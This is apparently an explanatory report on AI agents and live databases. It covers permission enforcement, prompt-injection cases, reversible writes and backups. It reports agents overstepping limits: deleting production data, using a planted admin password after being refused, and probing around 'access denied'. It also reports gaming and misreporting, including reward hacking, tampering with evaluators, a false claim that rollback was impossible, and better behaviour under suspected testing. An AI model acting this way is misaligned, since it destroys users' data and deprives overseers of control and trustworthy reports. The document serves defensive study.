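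The simplest measure is to restrict which tools an agent can see. The refund agent has no use for a command line, so it should not have one. Del Rosario, Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt (2025), in *Architecting Resilient LLM Agents*, suggest changing the set of tools at every step. If a plan is to calculate a total and then email it, the agent gets only the calculator during the calculation, so it cannot follow a planted instruction to send an email during that step.

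An agent may need a tool for its task but not at every step. The refund agent has no reason to call the refund procedure when a customer only asks where a parcel is. Models do not reliably limit themselves to the tools they need at a given moment. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites a test with 544 scenarios in which 6 of 11 agents chose a more powerful tool than they needed in over 30 per cent of cases.

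Checking a call's arguments means looking at which order, which recipient and how much money it involves. Developers cannot assume that their software does this. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (2026) reports an audit of common agent frameworks, the software kits developers use to build agents. The frameworks could restrict which tools an agent had, but by default they did not authorise individual calls. So an agent with a refund tool could use it on any order the tool could reach.

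Restrictions on returned data remove sensitive fields before the data reaches the model, so the agent cannot leak those fields. The shop's view does this with addresses.

Delegation is the easiest level to overlook. In an example from Surapani and colleagues, a user asks an agent to summarise the invoices in an inbox. One message contains a planted request for a payment, and the agent passes the request to a second agent that handles finance, without mentioning that the task was only to read. The second agent has a valid credential for payments, so the bank accepts the order. *Authority Is Not a String* (2026) proposes a remedy for coding agents, in which the software around the agent sets a ceiling on permissions for the whole task before the agent reads any files. Every sub-agent's permissions must stay within that ceiling.

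No single enforcement point can check all five levels well. According to Surapani and colleagues, a check close to the model has the most information about the task but is least able to enforce a decision, because the agent may reach the resource by another route. A check at the resource is hard to avoid but often can verify only who holds the credential. The shop's stored procedure has no way to detect that a conversation was about a late parcel, and a program that monitors the conversation cannot stop a request that goes straight to the database. Similarly, the big cloud providers' permission systems can establish that an agent may call a service, but not that a particular call serves the task a person gave it. Surapani and colleagues therefore recommend several checks in series.

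### Tests of enforcement systems

In *Progent*, Shi, He and colleagues (2025) tested a program that checks every call an agent makes to its tools. Before the agent reads anything from outside, a language model turns the user's request into a policy listing the permitted calls and their arguments. Ordinary code then blocks any call that does not match the policy.

Some tasks need more permissions as they go on. In the paper's example, a user asks an agent to carry out the instructions in an email, which are to summarise recent messages and post the summary on Slack, a workplace chat service. The language model proposes a new policy that includes Slack. Progent accepts a new policy P′ automatically only if the old policy P already allowed every call that P′ allows. In notation, this is A(P′) ⊆ A(P), where A(P) is the set of calls that P allows. Adding Slack fails this test, so it needs approval.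 A later change that restricts Slack messages to the user's own account passes. If a planted instruction leads the model to propose forwarding the inbox to a stranger, that also needs approval.

Shi and colleagues tested Progent on AgentDojo, a set of simulated banking, travel, office and Slack tasks with attacks planted in the material the tools return. Progent reduced the share of successful attacks from 39.9 to 1.0 per cent, and from 70.3 to 3.9 per cent on another test set, Agent Security Bench. The agents completed about as many ordinary tasks as before. The initial policy alone reduced the AgentDojo figure to 2.5 per cent, so most of the protection came from permissions set before the agent read any untrusted text.

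For these tests, the researchers had Progent approve every expansion automatically, to imitate a careless user. When a person reviewed the initial policy and each expansion on AgentDojo, no attack succeeded, and only 6 per cent of the proposed changes needed a decision. This result may overstate how well human review works. Most of the attacks that succeeded on Agent Security Bench used tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of legitimate ones, and Shi and colleagues doubted that people could tell the two apart without knowing in advance which tools to trust.

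The agent in these tests ran on GPT-4o, a model from 2024. Newer models resist more attacks on their own, but Progent still helped with Claude Sonnet 4, reducing the share of test attacks that succeeded from 6.8 to 0.5 per cent. Even at the lower rate, somebody who finds an attack that works may be able to repeat it.

Ji, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems*, tested SEAgent, a system based on mandatory access control, in which central rules decide what each program may do. SEAgent labels every tool by what it acts on, how sensitive its actions are and whether its output is trustworthy. It records which outputs have reached the agent. One rule blocks sensitive changes once the agent has read unvetted text from outside.

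SEAgent reduced the success rate of attacks on AgentDojo from 39.14 per cent to zero. On API-Bank, a different test set used to measure usefulness, the share of correct tool calls fell from 72.97 to 68.29 per cent. The share fell from 74 to 50 per cent on tasks that needed two tools, but rose on tasks that needed three or more. The test set has only 214 tasks, so chance may explain part of this difference. In another version of the test, SEAgent blocked two legitimate tasks in which the agent had consulted Wikipedia and then tried to record health data or book an appointment.

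The same rule would stop the refund agent from doing its job, which is to read an outside message and then make a sensitive change. The shop could have SEAgent ask a person each time, or label customers' messages as trusted and lose the protection. Limits on the refund itself suit this work better than a rule about where the agent's information came from.

CaMeL, another system, separates the model that plans from the model that reads untrusted data. The planning model sees only the user's request and fixes the sequence of tool calls, so hostile text cannot add a step. Ji and colleagues found that such text can still change a value used in a step. In their test, a homeowner asked the agent to give their daughter access to the front door, using an ID from a recent message, but an attacker had added a different ID to that message. The agent followed the correct plan and gave the attacker access.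 A refund agent with a fixed plan could similarly call the right procedure with the wrong order number, and only a check on who owns the order would stop it.

### Where narrow permissions fall short

The refund agent is an easy case because it does one job thousands of times, so it is worth a developer's time to spend a week on its permissions. A general assistant might debug a database in the morning and plan a conference in the afternoon, and each task needs different permissions. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) questions whether even a single task always has a unique smallest set of permissions. For example, an agent could confirm a delivery from the courier's records or from the customer's messages, and neither source is a narrower version of the other.

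*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) observes that people make mistakes when they write Progent's policies by hand. The software then enforces those mistakes. If a model writes the policies instead, hostile text can influence the updates. Progent's comparison catches any attempt to add permissions, but a person must still judge whether the addition is legitimate.

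One of Saltzer and Schroeder's eight principles, psychological acceptability, requires that protection be easy to use. Zhang and colleagues warn that people will not adopt very burdensome controls, or will switch them off. For open-ended work, companies that choose the middle position may have to either accept frequent interruptions or avoid them by granting broad permissions, which gives up much of the protection.

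A permitted action can also do harm. The lamp refund would pass all six layers, because a false claim looks the same in the database as a true one. Some harm involves no tool call. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* notes that Progent checks tool calls but not the text an agent writes, so it would not stop the refund agent from telling a customer that the shop owes them £500.

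Permissions that are harmless alone can become dangerous in combination. Suppose the refund agent can add notes to an order, and a second agent reads those notes and can raise the refund cap for trusted customers. Neither agent can make a large refund alone. But an attacker who gets the refund agent to write "identity confirmed by manager" may persuade the second agent to raise the cap, and the refund agent can then pay out more.

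Parisel (2026), in *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI*, proposes a way to find such combinations before deployment. The designer draws an arrow from one agent to another if the first can pass information to the second, either by writing something it reads or by exchanging messages, and if the actions they could affect are far enough apart or sensitive enough to matter. The designer then examines what all the connected agents could do together. The method identifies possible routes to harm but does not show which are likely, and it does not block anything while the agents run. Parisel illustrates it with an example instead of testing it on a real company. Surapani and colleagues found a related gap in the systems they reviewed, none of which uses an agent's task to limit how much it can learn from many permitted reads.

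Finally, attackers have a reason to target the enforcement point itself, which is weakest when it is another language model reading untrusted text. Ji and colleagues tested IsolateGPT, which keeps each tool in a separate compartment under a central planning model. It blocked nearly all attacks that came through tool results. But when the researchers put hostile text into documents the central model consulted, between 43 and 55 per cent of attacks succeeded, depending on the kind of harm. PostgreSQL's row rules do not have this weakness because the database does not interpret a customer's message as an instruction.

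Ordinary code has weaknesses too. SEAgent allows any action its rules don't cover, so a forgotten case goes through, whereas Progent blocks it. SEAgent also lets a user answer a warning with "always allow this pattern", so one hurried click could create a permanent exception that nobody reviews again.

The proxy is an attractive target because it holds the credentials. If one proxy uses a powerful database account to serve all of the shop's agents, an intruder who takes it over can reach everything those agents could and more. The developer can reduce this risk by giving the proxy only the narrow role of the agent it serves. An intruder could then send any request, but the database would still apply the £50 cap. It would also apply the row rules, as long as the shop's login system verifies each customer independently of the proxy.

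## The case for letting AI agents write and making changes reversible

An agent that stays within narrow permissions can still make a mistake, such as entering a lamp's price as £6 instead of £60. Some designers therefore expect prevention to fail occasionally and focus on making mistakes easy to undo. They would let agents write to live data, since much of an agent's usefulness comes from changing things.

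In *When Your AI Agent Has a Bad Day* (2026), Snowflake, a company that hosts business data, advises customers to plan how they will recover from an agent's mistakes. It reasons that an agent needs broad authority to do useful work and that having a person approve every step is expensive. Snowflake also sells the backups it recommends. Ang, Huang and colleagues reach a similar view in *Agentic Data Environments* (2026). They argue that automation brings many small gains, but its failures are sudden, very large and hard to reverse. A more reliable model makes disasters rarer but no smaller, so they want the systems around the agent to limit the damage.

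### Delayed deletion

The simplest form of undo is to wait before erasing anything. When a delete command arrives, the system hides the data, sets a time for the real deletion and leaves the storage untouched. Anyone with the right permission can cancel before that time, and the data reappears. Otherwise a background program erases it.

After the PocketOS deletion, Railway extended its dashboard's 48-hour delay to every deletion made through the API. According to Abdelwahab, it also began delaying the deletion of backups. A customer in Crane's position would now have two days to cancel the deletion, without having to reach the chief executive. Railway promised to make each token's level of access clearer, but did not announce tokens limited to particular operations.

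The delay covers commands sent to Railway. An agent that connects directly to the database can still run `DROP TABLE`, and whether anybody can undo that depends on the database software. *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database* (Kaya, Bozoğlan and Gündoğdu, 2026) compares nine products. ClickHouse keeps a dropped table for 480 seconds by default. Cassandra takes a snapshot (a copy of the data at one moment) before it drops or empties a table, but PostgreSQL and SQLite do neither.

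The researchers gave small AI models ordinary database chores with hidden traps, then tried each database's built-in undo where it had one. With default settings, the agents destroyed or altered protected rows in 14 per cent of trials on Cassandra and 16 per cent on ClickHouse. Undo reduced those figures to zero and 4 per cent. On PostgreSQL and SQLite, where no undo was available, the losses stayed at 14 and 16 per cent. The models were much smaller than the leading ones, so these rates are a poor guide to how often a stronger agent would make such mistakes. The undo commands work the same way whichever model made the mistake. However, the researchers ran them within seconds, and a team that noticed a dropped ClickHouse table after nine minutes would be too late to undo the drop.

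Delayed deletion also doesn't help undo changes to individual rows. ClickHouse can restore a dropped table but has no command to reverse an update, and Cassandra doesn't take a snapshot before an update.

### Snapshots and change logs

Point-in-time recovery can reverse any kind of change to the data. The database takes a full snapshot at intervals, say every midnight. Between snapshots it writes each change to a log, in order, and copies the log to separate storage. If an agent ruins a table at 18:00, staff load the midnight snapshot onto a server and replay the log to just before 18:00, which restores the data as it stood then.

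Restoring a database by replaying its log requires setup in advance. PostgreSQL archives its log only if an administrator turns archiving on, and MariaDB's equivalent log is also off by default. SQLite has no log to replay, so restoring a copy loses everything entered since the copy was made.

Kaya and colleagues tested recovery from scripted mistakes, without an AI model, on PostgreSQL, MySQL, MariaDB and SQLite. Without preparation, 68 of 80 combinations of mistake and database permanently destroyed protected rows, compared with none when the researchers used the minimum backup described in each vendor's documentation. On the three products that have user accounts, the restricted permissions that vendors recommend blocked every attempt to drop a table, but only a quarter of the mass deletions and none of the mass updates, because an account that can edit rows can also edit them wrongly.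 This is good evidence that recovery covers mistakes that permissions miss. It does not show how much a business would lose, because the researchers took each backup just before the mistake, with no real work in between.

Restoring a database may also not remove everything the agent added. One scripted mistake created a new administrator account. On MySQL and MariaDB, the account survived the restore because the backup covered only the application's data, while PostgreSQL's restore removed it. After an incident on MySQL or MariaDB, staff need to check the list of accounts separately, or an intruder could keep full access to a database that looks repaired.

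### Branches and staged changes

An agent's changes are easier to undo if they stay apart from the live data until somebody has checked them. A program can cancel a database transaction until it commits the changes, which makes them final. But transactions are meant to be short, and some database products can't cancel every kind of change. PostgreSQL can cancel a `DROP TABLE` inside an open transaction, but MySQL commits the transaction before it drops the table, so cancelling has no effect.

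A branch is a separate version of the database that can last for days. Most branching systems use copy-on-write. The new branch starts as a set of pointers to the existing data, so creating it copies almost nothing. When the agent changes something, the system writes the new version for the branch alone and leaves the original in place. Gou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Git4Data*, added branches to a database called MatrixOne, using commands that a shop could apply to a table of prices:

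```sql
CREATE SNAPSHOT base FOR TABLE prices;
DATA BRANCH CREATE TABLE prices_draft FROM prices{snapshot='base'};

-- The agent edits prices_draft while the shop keeps using prices.

CREATE SNAPSHOT live FOR TABLE prices;
CREATE SNAPSHOT draft FOR TABLE prices_draft;
DATA BRANCH DIFF prices{snapshot='live'} AGAINST prices_draft{snapshot='draft'};
DATA BRANCH MERGE prices_draft{snapshot='draft'} INTO prices WHEN CONFLICT FAIL;
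```

The `DIFF` command lists the rows that differ, so a reviewer who sees a lamp go from £60 to £6 can stop before merging. The `MERGE` command compares both versions with the snapshot they started from. If only the agent or only the staff changed a row, the live table ends up with that change. If both changed the same row in different ways, the merge stops by default, but the shop can choose `SKIP` to keep the live row or `ACCEPT` to take the agent's.

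Creating a branch of a 100 GB table took 0.2 seconds and about 300 KB of storage, while a full copy took nearly two minutes and 34 GB. After the researchers changed 1,000 rows, the built-in comparison took 0.19 seconds, and an ordinary query that did the same job took more than five minutes.

Such speed matters because agents use branches more heavily than people do. Liu, Ponnapalli and colleagues (2025) reported in *Supporting Our AI Overlords* that agents on Neon, a database host, created 20 times as many branches as people and rolled back 50 times as often. The researchers expect agents to try many possible changes in parallel and discard most of them.

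Existing products struggled with that kind of work. *BranchBench* (Ang, Durand and colleagues, 2026) simulated five kinds of agent project, and no system finished all five within the two-hour limit. Neon was 25 times slower than Dolt, a rival product, at creating branches and 1,500 times slower at switching between them, and its hosted service allowed only 20 live branches at once. But as branches and changes built up, reading from Dolt's branches became up to 4,000 times slower than reading from Neon's. A few months later, Gou and colleagues tested their own system, Git4Data, on a simulation with 1,000 agents. It finished in 400 seconds, while Dolt failed to finish in two hours. A shop that opens one branch for each batch of price changes would put much less load on a database than these benchmarks do.

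Bauplan, a company that hosts data pipelines (programs that turn raw data into finished tables), already uses branches on a large scale. Its customers' agents work on branches that people review before merging. *GitLake* (Sheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reported hundreds of thousands of new branches a week, with 95 per cent created within about 80 milliseconds. About ten merges per 100,000 attempts caused a conflict. That rate would probably be higher in an order database, where staff edit rows all day. Bauplan's tables come from code, so they conflict only when people or agents change the same code at the same time.

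In an earlier prototype at Bauplan, agents repaired broken pipelines on branches, and each repair had to pass correctness checks before merging. Tagliabue and Greco (2025), in *Safe, Untrusted, "Proof-Carrying" AI Agents*, concluded that untrusted agents can work safely on production data. Their safety depends on the checks, however. Suppose two agents each promise the last lamp in stock to a different customer. They change different orders, so the database finds no conflict, and each branch looks correct by itself. After both merges, the shop has sold one lamp twice. Gou and colleagues list this kind of problem as unsolved. Sheng and colleagues used a formal model of their own system to find another gap. A failed job can leave a half-finished branch, and if a second agent starts from that branch and merges its work, the half-finished tables go live.

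Staged changes apply the same idea to settings and table structure. On Railway, removing a database through the dashboard has no effect until the user has seen a list of pending changes and pressed "deploy". Prisma 8, a tool for changing database structure, marks every step in a plan that would destroy data, so a reviewer can spot a dropped column in a long list of harmless edits. Approval covers only the listed steps, and the tool will not run a plan if the database has changed since the plan was made. *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database* (Madden, 2026) described an upcoming service that would test each plan on a copy of the live database and take a backup before running it. Madden also conceded that an agent with the database password can bypass Prisma and connect directly.

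Staged changes and branches both need a reviewer, and Sheng and colleagues expect reviewing to become the bottleneck because agents can propose changes faster than people can read them. An organization could merge small changes automatically and rely on backups to recover from bad ones, which makes it important that the backups survive.

### Backups the agent cannot delete

Undo fails if the credential that deletes the data can also delete the backups. Of the trials Kaya and colleagues ran with default settings, 392 ended in permanent loss. In 215 of those, the only thing lost was a backup copy of the orders table, stored next to the original. Usually the agent was following its instructions. In one task, it was told to remove every table not on a list, and the list left out the backup. In another, it needed disk space, and the backup was the easiest thing to delete.

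In February 2026, a coding agent that was moving the systems of DataTalks.Club, an online community, deleted the live database and its automatic snapshots. The company got its data back a day later from a snapshot that Amazon's support staff held. As at PocketOS, neither the agent nor the customer could reach the copy that saved the company.

A company can arrange this deliberately by sending its backups to a separate account, using a credential that isn't stored anywhere the agent can read. Write-once storage adds a further barrier because nobody can alter or delete a backup kept there. In Snowflake, this rule applies even to the customer's own account administrator. This helps because agents sometimes gain more authority than they were given. In the main set of trials with restricted permissions, agents came across a planted administrator password 106 times and used it 24 times, mostly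 after the database had rejected a command. One agent used it to delete the backup copy of the orders.

Write-once backups have a cost. If a customer asks the shop to erase their details, the backups will still contain them until they expire.

### Ten minutes, 40 hours and three days

How much a shop loses depends on how soon somebody notices and whether the agent deleted or changed data. Suppose the shop's database host keeps deleted tables for 48 hours. At midnight each day, the shop also copies its visible tables to an independent account, where it keeps each copy for 30 days. The shop does not keep a change log.

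At 18:00 on Monday, an agent deletes the table of warranty registrations, which gains ten entries an hour from a form on the website. At the same time, it changes the price of a lamp from £60 to £6. The shop sells four of these lamps an hour, and we assume for simplicity that the lower price attracts no extra buyers.

| Found after | Deleted warranty table | Wrong lamp price |
|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | Every old entry returns; about 2 new ones failed | At most 1 or 2 lamps sold at £6 |
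| 40 hours | Every old entry returns; about 400 new ones failed | 160 lamps sold at £6, £8,640 lost |
| 3 days | 180 old entries lost; about 720 new ones failed | 288 lamps sold at £6, £15,552 lost |

After 40 hours, staff can still cancel the deletion with eight hours to spare. After three days, the host has erased the table, and the newest backup that contains it dates from 00:00 on Monday. The 180 registrations that arrived between then and 18:00 are lost, though a change log stored with the backups would have saved them. No backup can recover the 720 that the website failed to record. If the shop had kept only its last three daily backups, all three would date from after the deletion, and the shop would have lost the whole table.

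The 48-hour delay doesn't help with the lamp's price, because the agent didn't delete anything. Staff can look up the old price in Monday's backup and correct it within minutes, but the shop has already sold lamps too cheaply. Restoring the whole database to Monday morning would make things worse. If the shop takes 50 orders an hour, the restore would erase about 4,500 orders, nearly all of them correct.

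In *Can You Undo It?*, Waghmare and Sufi (2026) studied this problem in text files. After an agent edited a file and another writer made a legitimate change, they restored the copy saved before the agent's edit, which erased the other writer's change in all eight tests. A merge that compared the versions removed only the agent's edit when the two changes were in separate paragraphs. When both had changed the same line, the merge left the file as it was for a person to resolve.

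Databases add a further difficulty because later entries may be calculated from the wrong value. The £6 price goes into invoices, the accounts and perhaps the forecast used to decide how many lamps to order. *MemTX* (2026) describes a way to trace such effects in an agent's memory. Each record links to the records it came from. When somebody withdraws a false record, the system follows the links, withdraws the conclusions that depended on it and sets aside any summaries for rebuilding. If the agent has already paid a refund because of the false record, the system marks the payment as irreversible. This works only where the system saved the links, and an ordinary sales forecast has no link back to the price of one lamp.

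An AI agent could help with the repair, but it may also damage correct rows. *From Outcomes to Components* (2026) examined 108 repairs that AI models proposed for corrupted databases, and 33 targeted the wrong rows. With direct evidence of the fault, the median repair recovered everything. When the researchers grouped the reports by time instead, the median repair recovered about half. A shop that finds an error after three days may have only that vaguer kind of evidence, so it would be wise to try the repair on a branch.

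An agent's own account of its mistake is an unreliable guide to what needs restoring. In July 2025 an agent from the coding company Replit deleted the live database of an app built by the founder of SaaStr, a software business community, and told him that a rollback was impossible. The platform's rollback then restored the data. In at least a fifth of the trials by Kaya and colleagues that caused damage, the agent gave no usable account of it, mostly because it ran out of turns before it could report. The researchers advise comparing the database with an earlier state instead.

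### Disclosures and payments

According to Waghmare and Sufi, a change can be exactly reversed only if there is a full record of the earlier state, an actor can restore that state without anyone else's help, and no outsider has seen the change or acted on it. In draft ratings made with AI help, they classed 115 of 536 tools that agents use as irreversible. When one of the researchers reviewed 148 of the ratings, again with AI help, 75 of the new ratings matched the drafts, 67 were stricter, and six were more lenient.

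If an agent sends a customer's address to a stranger, a backup cannot undo the disclosure, and having the agent work on a branch or replica of the database does not prevent it. Ang, Huang and colleagues therefore combine branches with rules about where data may go. In their example of an agent that prepares tax returns, one rule allows receipts to leave the database only as totals across several users. The database enforces this rule, so their proposal still relies partly on restricting access. Reversible writes can replace some limits on what an agent may change, but not the limits on what it may read and send.

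The usual approach to payments and messages is to hold them back. *Cordon* (Chen and Dong, 2026) treats an agent's whole task as one transaction. The system writes the agent's local changes to a separate copy of the data and holds anything meant for the outside world in an outbox. When the task passes its checks, the system commits the changes and releases what is in the outbox.

The shop could hold each refund for an hour in this way, and a manager who spotted a run of false claims could cancel the refunds before any money moved. This helps only if somebody notices within the hour, and it makes honest customers wait an hour longer. Once the money has gone, the shop can't undo the refund. It can try to compensate for the mistake by asking for the money back, but the customer may refuse.

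An outbox is also awkward when the agent needs an answer before it can continue. For example, an AI agent that has to book a flight to match a hotel booking cannot find out whether the hotel has accepted while the request is still in the outbox.

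## Whether an AI's own restraint can count as a safeguard

Even with isolation, narrow permissions and reversible changes, only the agent can prevent some harms, such as the shop's £45 refund on a false claim. The shop then depends on the agent's restraint, which is its tendency not to take harmful actions that are within its power. Restraint comes from the developer's training, the users' instructions and the model's own judgement.

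The three positions on data access differ mainly in how much they rely on the AI's own restraint. Supporters of strict isolation hardly rely on it at all to protect live data, and supporters of narrow permissions rely on it only for choices within those permissions. Supporters of reversible writes need more from the model. It has to make few enough mistakes for people to keep up with the repairs, and it has to stop and ask before doing anything irreversible.

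### Incidents besides PocketOS

The PocketOS agent broke written rules against destructive commands. A Replit agent also broke its instructions in July 2025, when it deleted a live database after SaaStr's founder, Jason Lemkin, had declared a code freeze, an instruction to change nothing. The deletion was later rolled back. The database held records on more than 1,200 executives, and the agent could write to it because Replit did not yet separate development from production by default. Most of the details come from Lemkin's posts, but Replit's chief executive confirmed the deletion and announced that the company would introduce the separation.

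A year later, another agent seems to have misunderstood a command rather than defied a rule. *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* (Antipov, 2026) retells a developer's Reddit post about Claude Opus 5. The developer had connected the agent directly to the live Supabase database of a personal website and allowed it to run commands and repair the database by itself. The agent ran `prisma migrate diff`, which compares two versions of a database's structure, and named the live database as the "shadow database". Prisma uses a shadow database as scratch space, wiping it at the start of each run and rebuilding the tables from saved files. All 22 tables lost their data, and two disappeared because the saved files were too old to include them. The developer recovered part of the data from backups and had to rebuild the site and refill the database.

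The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue, dates the case to 28 July 2026 and links three reports, but the story comes from one Reddit user's account. Prisma does confirm that the command wipes the shadow database without asking first, and its documentation warns users against entering the live database's address there. Eleven days before the incident, Prisma (2026) had extended a safety checkpoint for AI agents to a different command that can lose data, `prisma db push --accept-data-loss`. The agent instead deleted data with a command that sounds like a planning step. An instruction never to delete data might not have helped, because the agent apparently had not identified the command as one that would delete data.

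The evidence is weaker for a deletion in October 2026 that destroyed the finished edit of a Swedish television series, *The Challenge*. Anonymous sources told the newspaper Aftonbladet that the production company, Mastiff, had given an AI agent access to its server and that the agent erased the season, according to Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release*. Over the course of a day, the broadcaster, TV4, first blamed a technical fault, then denied that any AI agent had acted independently, and finally blamed human error at Mastiff "and not AI", according to The Insider's *ИИ-агент удалил смонтированный сезон шведского реалити-шоу The Challenge*. Neither report describes what permissions any agent had. Both say that the backup failed, so editors had to start again from the surviving raw footage, and TV4 moved the premiere to 2027.

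Other stories have even less evidence behind them. TechRadar's *Do not let programs run commands on your machine* reported in September 2026 that Claude Code had deleted 48,218 files in 103 seconds. Its only source was a Reddit post that had already been taken down.

The best-documented cases come from AI developers that can read their own agents' logs. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), a safety report, describes a user who authorised an agent to delete three virtual machines (simulated computers). The agent could not find machines with those names, so it chose three others without asking, stopped the programs running on them and removed working folders. It stopped when the user objected, and acknowledged that unsaved work on one machine might be lost. The agent evidently had permission to delete machines that the user had not named. OpenAI did not report whether anyone recovered the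 work. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* lists incidents from the company's records, including an agent that tried to change the structure of a production database.

METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* collects 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against their users' intentions. METR, which evaluates AI models, found 18 of them in its own tests and received two from companies anonymously. Of the 24 that came from public documents, 21 were in Anthropic's safety reports and three in an OpenAI blog post. Anthropic's large share probably has more to do with how much it publishes than with how badly its models behave. METR cannot rule out much worse incidents that companies missed or did not disclose.

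None of these cases includes a count of the tasks that went well, so we can't tell whether the failure rate is closer to one lost database in ten thousand jobs, which would be alarming, or one in ten million, which might compare well with human staff. Newspapers also report the most striking failures and rarely hear of deletions that the database blocked or that somebody reversed within minutes. Their stories therefore make the typical failure seem more dramatic than it is, and may understate how many failures there are. Even without the failure rate, the incidents show which permissions made the damage possible and which copies survived.

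### How often agents break limits in tests

Controlled tests record successes as well as failures, though the tasks are artificial. In Anthropic's test of destructive actions on production systems, Claude Opus 4.5 failed 25.0 per cent of the time, Opus 4.6 (the PocketOS model) 8.2 per cent and Claude Mythos Preview 0.8 per cent, according to *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a set of notes on the Mythos Preview system card.

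Progress at OpenAI was less steady. One of its tests places a user's changes and data in an agent's workspace and checks whether the agent overwrites them while doing a job. GPT-5.5 scored 0.88 out of 1 for avoiding this, and the newer GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.83. OpenAI had given earlier models extra written warnings in this test and trained GPT-5.6 to work without them, which may explain part of the difference. Luna, the smallest model in the new family, scored 0.73.

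Results improved again two months later. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes tests that placed agents in realistic email, sales and project software, with ambiguous instructions and similar-looking items to confuse them. Every task could be completed safely. GPT-5.6 Sol took a destructive action in 2.9 per cent of these tests and GPT-6 Astra in none. Unauthorised transactions, which more closely resemble the shop's refunds, fell from 38.0 to 6.8 per cent.

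The same tests show that written instructions help. When OpenAI gave the models a policy on when to ask for the user's approval, Sol's destructive actions fell to zero and its unauthorised transactions to 7.4 per cent. Astra's unauthorised transactions fell to 4.3 per cent. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found a larger effect when it gave Astra hard hacking exercises in a simulation where internet access seemed to be on by accident. When the rules did not mention the internet, Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs. When the rules more explicitly ruled it out, Astra did so in 2 of 500. An organisation that doesn't write down its limits therefore misses an easy way to reduce risk substantially, though even the more explicit rules did not prevent every attack.

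Agents also meet obstacles that nobody has explained to them. OpenAI tested how its models responded to messages such as "access denied". Sol looked for a way around the restriction in 64 per cent of runs and Astra in 19 per cent. Most of these situations had low stakes, and OpenAI had switched off the outside controls that might have blocked these attempts.

To test the models on something more like ordinary work, OpenAI took 54,218 coding tasks from its own staff, replayed each one up to the last turn and had both models finish it with simulated tools. An automatic monitor then looked for behaviour that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without approval. It flagged Sol 73 times and Astra 34 times (0.063 per cent of tasks for Astra). In one of Astra's cases, a user wanted test accounts in a staging workspace. The normal interface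 rejected the request, so the agent tried to create the accounts directly in the database. Although the monitor flagged Astra fewer times overall, it flagged Astra more often than Sol for searching for credentials, which is how the PocketOS deletion began.

Models may behave better when they suspect a test. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found signs of this suspicion in 41 to 51 per cent of Astra's runs, depending on how long the model reasoned. It concluded that low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence either way. The blog post *GPT-6 Astra The System Card Alignment and What Comes Next* objects to broad claims about a model's alignment based on everyday tasks. This objection matters less to a shop, because it needs the agent to do everyday tasks.

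A model can know a rule and still break it. In June 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5 still sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goal, and that analysis of its internal activity indicated it was aware of transgressing. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* (2026) found that every model it analysed sometimes tried to break the rules of the institute's hacking exercises, with no clear trend as models became more capable. When asked afterwards, models described their actions as wrong less than half the time. In one exercise, which a setup error had made impossible to solve, the model ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's own systems. AISI credits the secure design of those systems with stopping it.

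In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan launched its Frontier Hazard Tracker, which compares models on 17 benchmarks. One measures how often an agent cheats by passing a task's check without doing the task properly. Thaman (2026), in *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, gives examples of such shortcuts, including skipping verification steps and tampering with the functions that evaluate the work. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* reported that, across Gray Swan's 25 scenarios, GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least, at 0.8 per cent, and Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 each cheated 4.1 per cent of the time. The rates were 50.9 per cent for Grok 4.7 and 62.8 per cent for Gemini 3.8 Flash, according to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*.

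These figures measure cheating on tasks, not damage to databases. An agent can fake a test result without deleting any data, or honestly mistake a live database for scratch space. The range matters more to a database owner than any single rate, because switching to a cheaper model could greatly change how an agent treats limits without changing the database's permissions.

### One error in 10,000 tasks

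A low error rate can still produce frequent accidents if an agent does enough work. Let p be the chance that the agent makes a destructive error on one task, and n the number of tasks. If errors on different tasks are independent, the chance of at least one is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

At its limit of 20 refunds an hour, the shop's refund agent would do about 15,000 tasks a month. If it makes one destructive error in 10,000 tasks, it would average 1.5 errors a month, and the chance of at least one in a month is 1 − 0.9999¹⁵⁰⁰⁰, or about 78 per cent.

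The rate of one in 10,000 is an assumption, since none of the tests above measured how often agents destroy live data in ordinary use. It is not especially pessimistic. Flags in OpenAI's simulation were about six times as frequent, though they covered many kinds of misbehaviour. Anthropic found one kind of overreach in fewer than 0.01 per cent of the responses it monitored, but a task may take many responses, so the rate per task could be higher.

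If a barrier outside the model stops 99 per cent of destructive errors, only one error per million tasks gets through, and the monthly chance of damage falls to 1.5 per cent.

| Arrangement | Average damaging errors a month | Chance of at least one in a month | Chance of at least one in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent alone | 1.5 | 78% | Almost certain |
| Agent ten times more reliable | 0.15 | 14% | 83% |
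| Barrier that stops 99% | 0.015 | 1.5% | 16% |
| The same barrier, but one error in ten avoids it | 0.16 | 15% | 86% |
| Barrier that stops 99% and an agent ten times more reliable | 0.0015 | 0.15% | 1.8% |

Without the barrier, the agent would have to become a hundred times more reliable to achieve the same result. But the calculation assumes the barrier is independent, meaning it works equally well on whatever errors the agent makes. If one error in ten reaches the data by a route the barrier does not cover, such as a stray token or an unexpected command, most of the benefit disappears. Even a perfect barrier on the other routes would then leave a 14 per cent chance of damage each month. The Opus 5 agent found such a route, so looking for uncovered routes may reduce the risk more than strengthening a barrier that already works well.

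Real errors are probably not independent either. A misleading table name can mislead the same agent every time it does the same job. That makes a month with no errors more likely, but it also means more errors in the months that have them.

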